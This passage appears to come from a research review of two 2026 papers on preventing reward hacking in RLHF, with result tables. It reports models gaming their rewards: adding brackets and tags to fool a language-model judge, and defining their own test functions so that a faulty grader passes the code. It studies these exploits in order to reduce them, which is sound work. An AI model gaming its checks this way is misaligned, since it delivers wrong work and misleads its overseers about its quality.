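A judge that stray brackets can fool may give very different scores to nearly identical answers. If real quality changes gradually, such a jump must be an error. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore steer training away from policies whose expected proxy reward J changes sharply with their parameters. They maximise

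J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on the squared length of the gradient. To estimate the penalty's effect, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again on the same answers. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The table shows results for Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. The chat column shows the win rate against reference answers. The other columns show accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics, with the reward from either a program or a language-model judge.

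| Training | Chat | Mathematics, program | Mathematics, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 27.6% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty helped most where the reward was easiest to exploit. In the experiments scored by a judge, models trained without a penalty learned to add brackets and formatting tags that earned high scores for wrong answers. The KL penalty prevented most of this but also limited learning. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 56.2%.

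Resetting the reference model during training in theory amounts to lowering β, but Ackermann and colleagues found that no single β matched the results of resets. On summaries, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, though they made no difference to a Qwen model that already won 82.5% of comparisons. During long stages, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. This suggests that resets help by changing the path training takes, which the formula for the optimum leaves out.

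The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also covers only sharp errors, where a small change is enough to remove the high reward. It doesn't cover wrong answers that keep their high reward under small changes, and the gradient penalty could even favour them. The silent teacher may be an example, since small changes would be unlikely to alter a policy that reliably says nothing.

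### Anchoring the default persona

A chat model has a default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this persona also influences behaviour under other instructions. Their method trains for reward under one system prompt and applies a KL penalty only to the model's answers under its default prompt. The penalty therefore does not directly limit how the policy changes on the task.

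They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a faulty grader. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full reward if that function ran without error. The table averages results over four system prompts, including one that forbade cheating. Inoculation prompting, one of the methods compared, trains the model under a prompt that encourages cheating so that it will cheat less under other prompts.

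| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with default-persona penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

The ordinary KL penalty stopped the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt. The default-persona penalty also stopped the cheating and kept the gain in accuracy. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, but they were applied to different inputs, and the same weight can constrain a model more on some inputs than on others. Zhao and colleagues report only one weight for the ordinary penalty in this comparison, so a lower weight might have kept more of the gain.

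The default-persona penalty does not apply under the training prompt, yet cheating almost disappeared there too. The paper suggests that the penalty makes cheating less likely under all prompts, so training rarely samples it and cannot reinforce it. Its supervised experiments fit this explanation. When the same model learned to cheat from demonstrations, a similar penalty reduced cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but the model still cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt. The method may therefore offer much less protection when a model already cheats often enough for reward to reinforce the cheating.
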